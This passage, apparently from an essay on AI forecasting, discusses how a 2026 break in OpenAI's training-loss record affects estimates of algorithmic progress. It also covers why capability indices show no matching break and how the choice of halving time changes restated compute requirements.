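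Lower figures for physical compute raise the share of progress that analysts must credit to algorithms. Suppose a new model has 60 times the effective compute of an older one. If analysts believe it used ten times as much physical compute, they will conclude that algorithms improved sixfold. If it really used only four times as much, algorithms improved 15-fold, and their share of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, rises from 44% to 66%.

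The correction works only if analysts overestimated the newer model by more than the older one. Kaplan's ceiling covers most of one company's models in one year, so it doesn't give a new halving time. But it fits poorly with the finding by Mertens and colleagues that computation accounts for 80–90% of the best models' performance.

### Why capability scores show no matching break

METR finds no break in February 2026 in its own capability index or in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If loss measured everything that matters, these scores should have accelerated then too. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on 5 December. They think models also differ in how effectively they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that using it well can raise scores while loss barely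 changes. OpenAI's models have varied over time in the balance between lower loss and better use of output. Techkoll reports that METR presented the idea as a possible explanation, in a research note that had less review than METR's full reports.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two models from the plateau, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the capability scale and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan likewise wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability but left loss almost unchanged.

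The breaks in capability did not coincide with the break in OpenAI's loss. Nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), observes that OpenAI's best scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, with the first reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. He suspects that each company got the same one-time boost from reinforcement learning. His dates come from sparse, noisy data.

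Ivanov used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much improvement does not show up in loss. Among models with equal loss, capability rose 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point annual gain of the best downloadable models. The 95% interval for that share is 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is unsure whether the share applies to the leading companies' private models. A conversion factor derived from loss would therefore leave out much of the progress that the benchmark-based rates include.

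### Carrying a 2025 figure forward

The break in OpenAI's record comes after 2025, so it has little bearing on conversions among 2020, 2022 and 2025. The record also starts too late to test any rate for 2020–2022. The one complication is gw's backlog, the possibility that OpenAI's researchers had already found some of the methods behind the 2026 models by 2025. If so, "2025 algorithms" were better than those used in the models released that year, and the factor from 2020 to 2025 should be somewhat larger.

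A fixed halving time is unsafe for later years. Suppose someone restates a requirement from the start of 2025 for the start of 2027. An eight-month halving time throughout divides the requirement by 8. If that halving time held only until February 2026 and then changed to one of the invented values above, the piecewise formula gives a divisor of about 6.5 for ten months and about 52 for 2.7 months. Cotra's medium-horizon requirement, 1.7e32 2025-FLOP at the eight-month rate, would become 2.6e31 with the ten-month value and 3.2e30 with the 2.7-month value. OpenAI could narrow that range considerably by publishing the training computation for the same 13 models.
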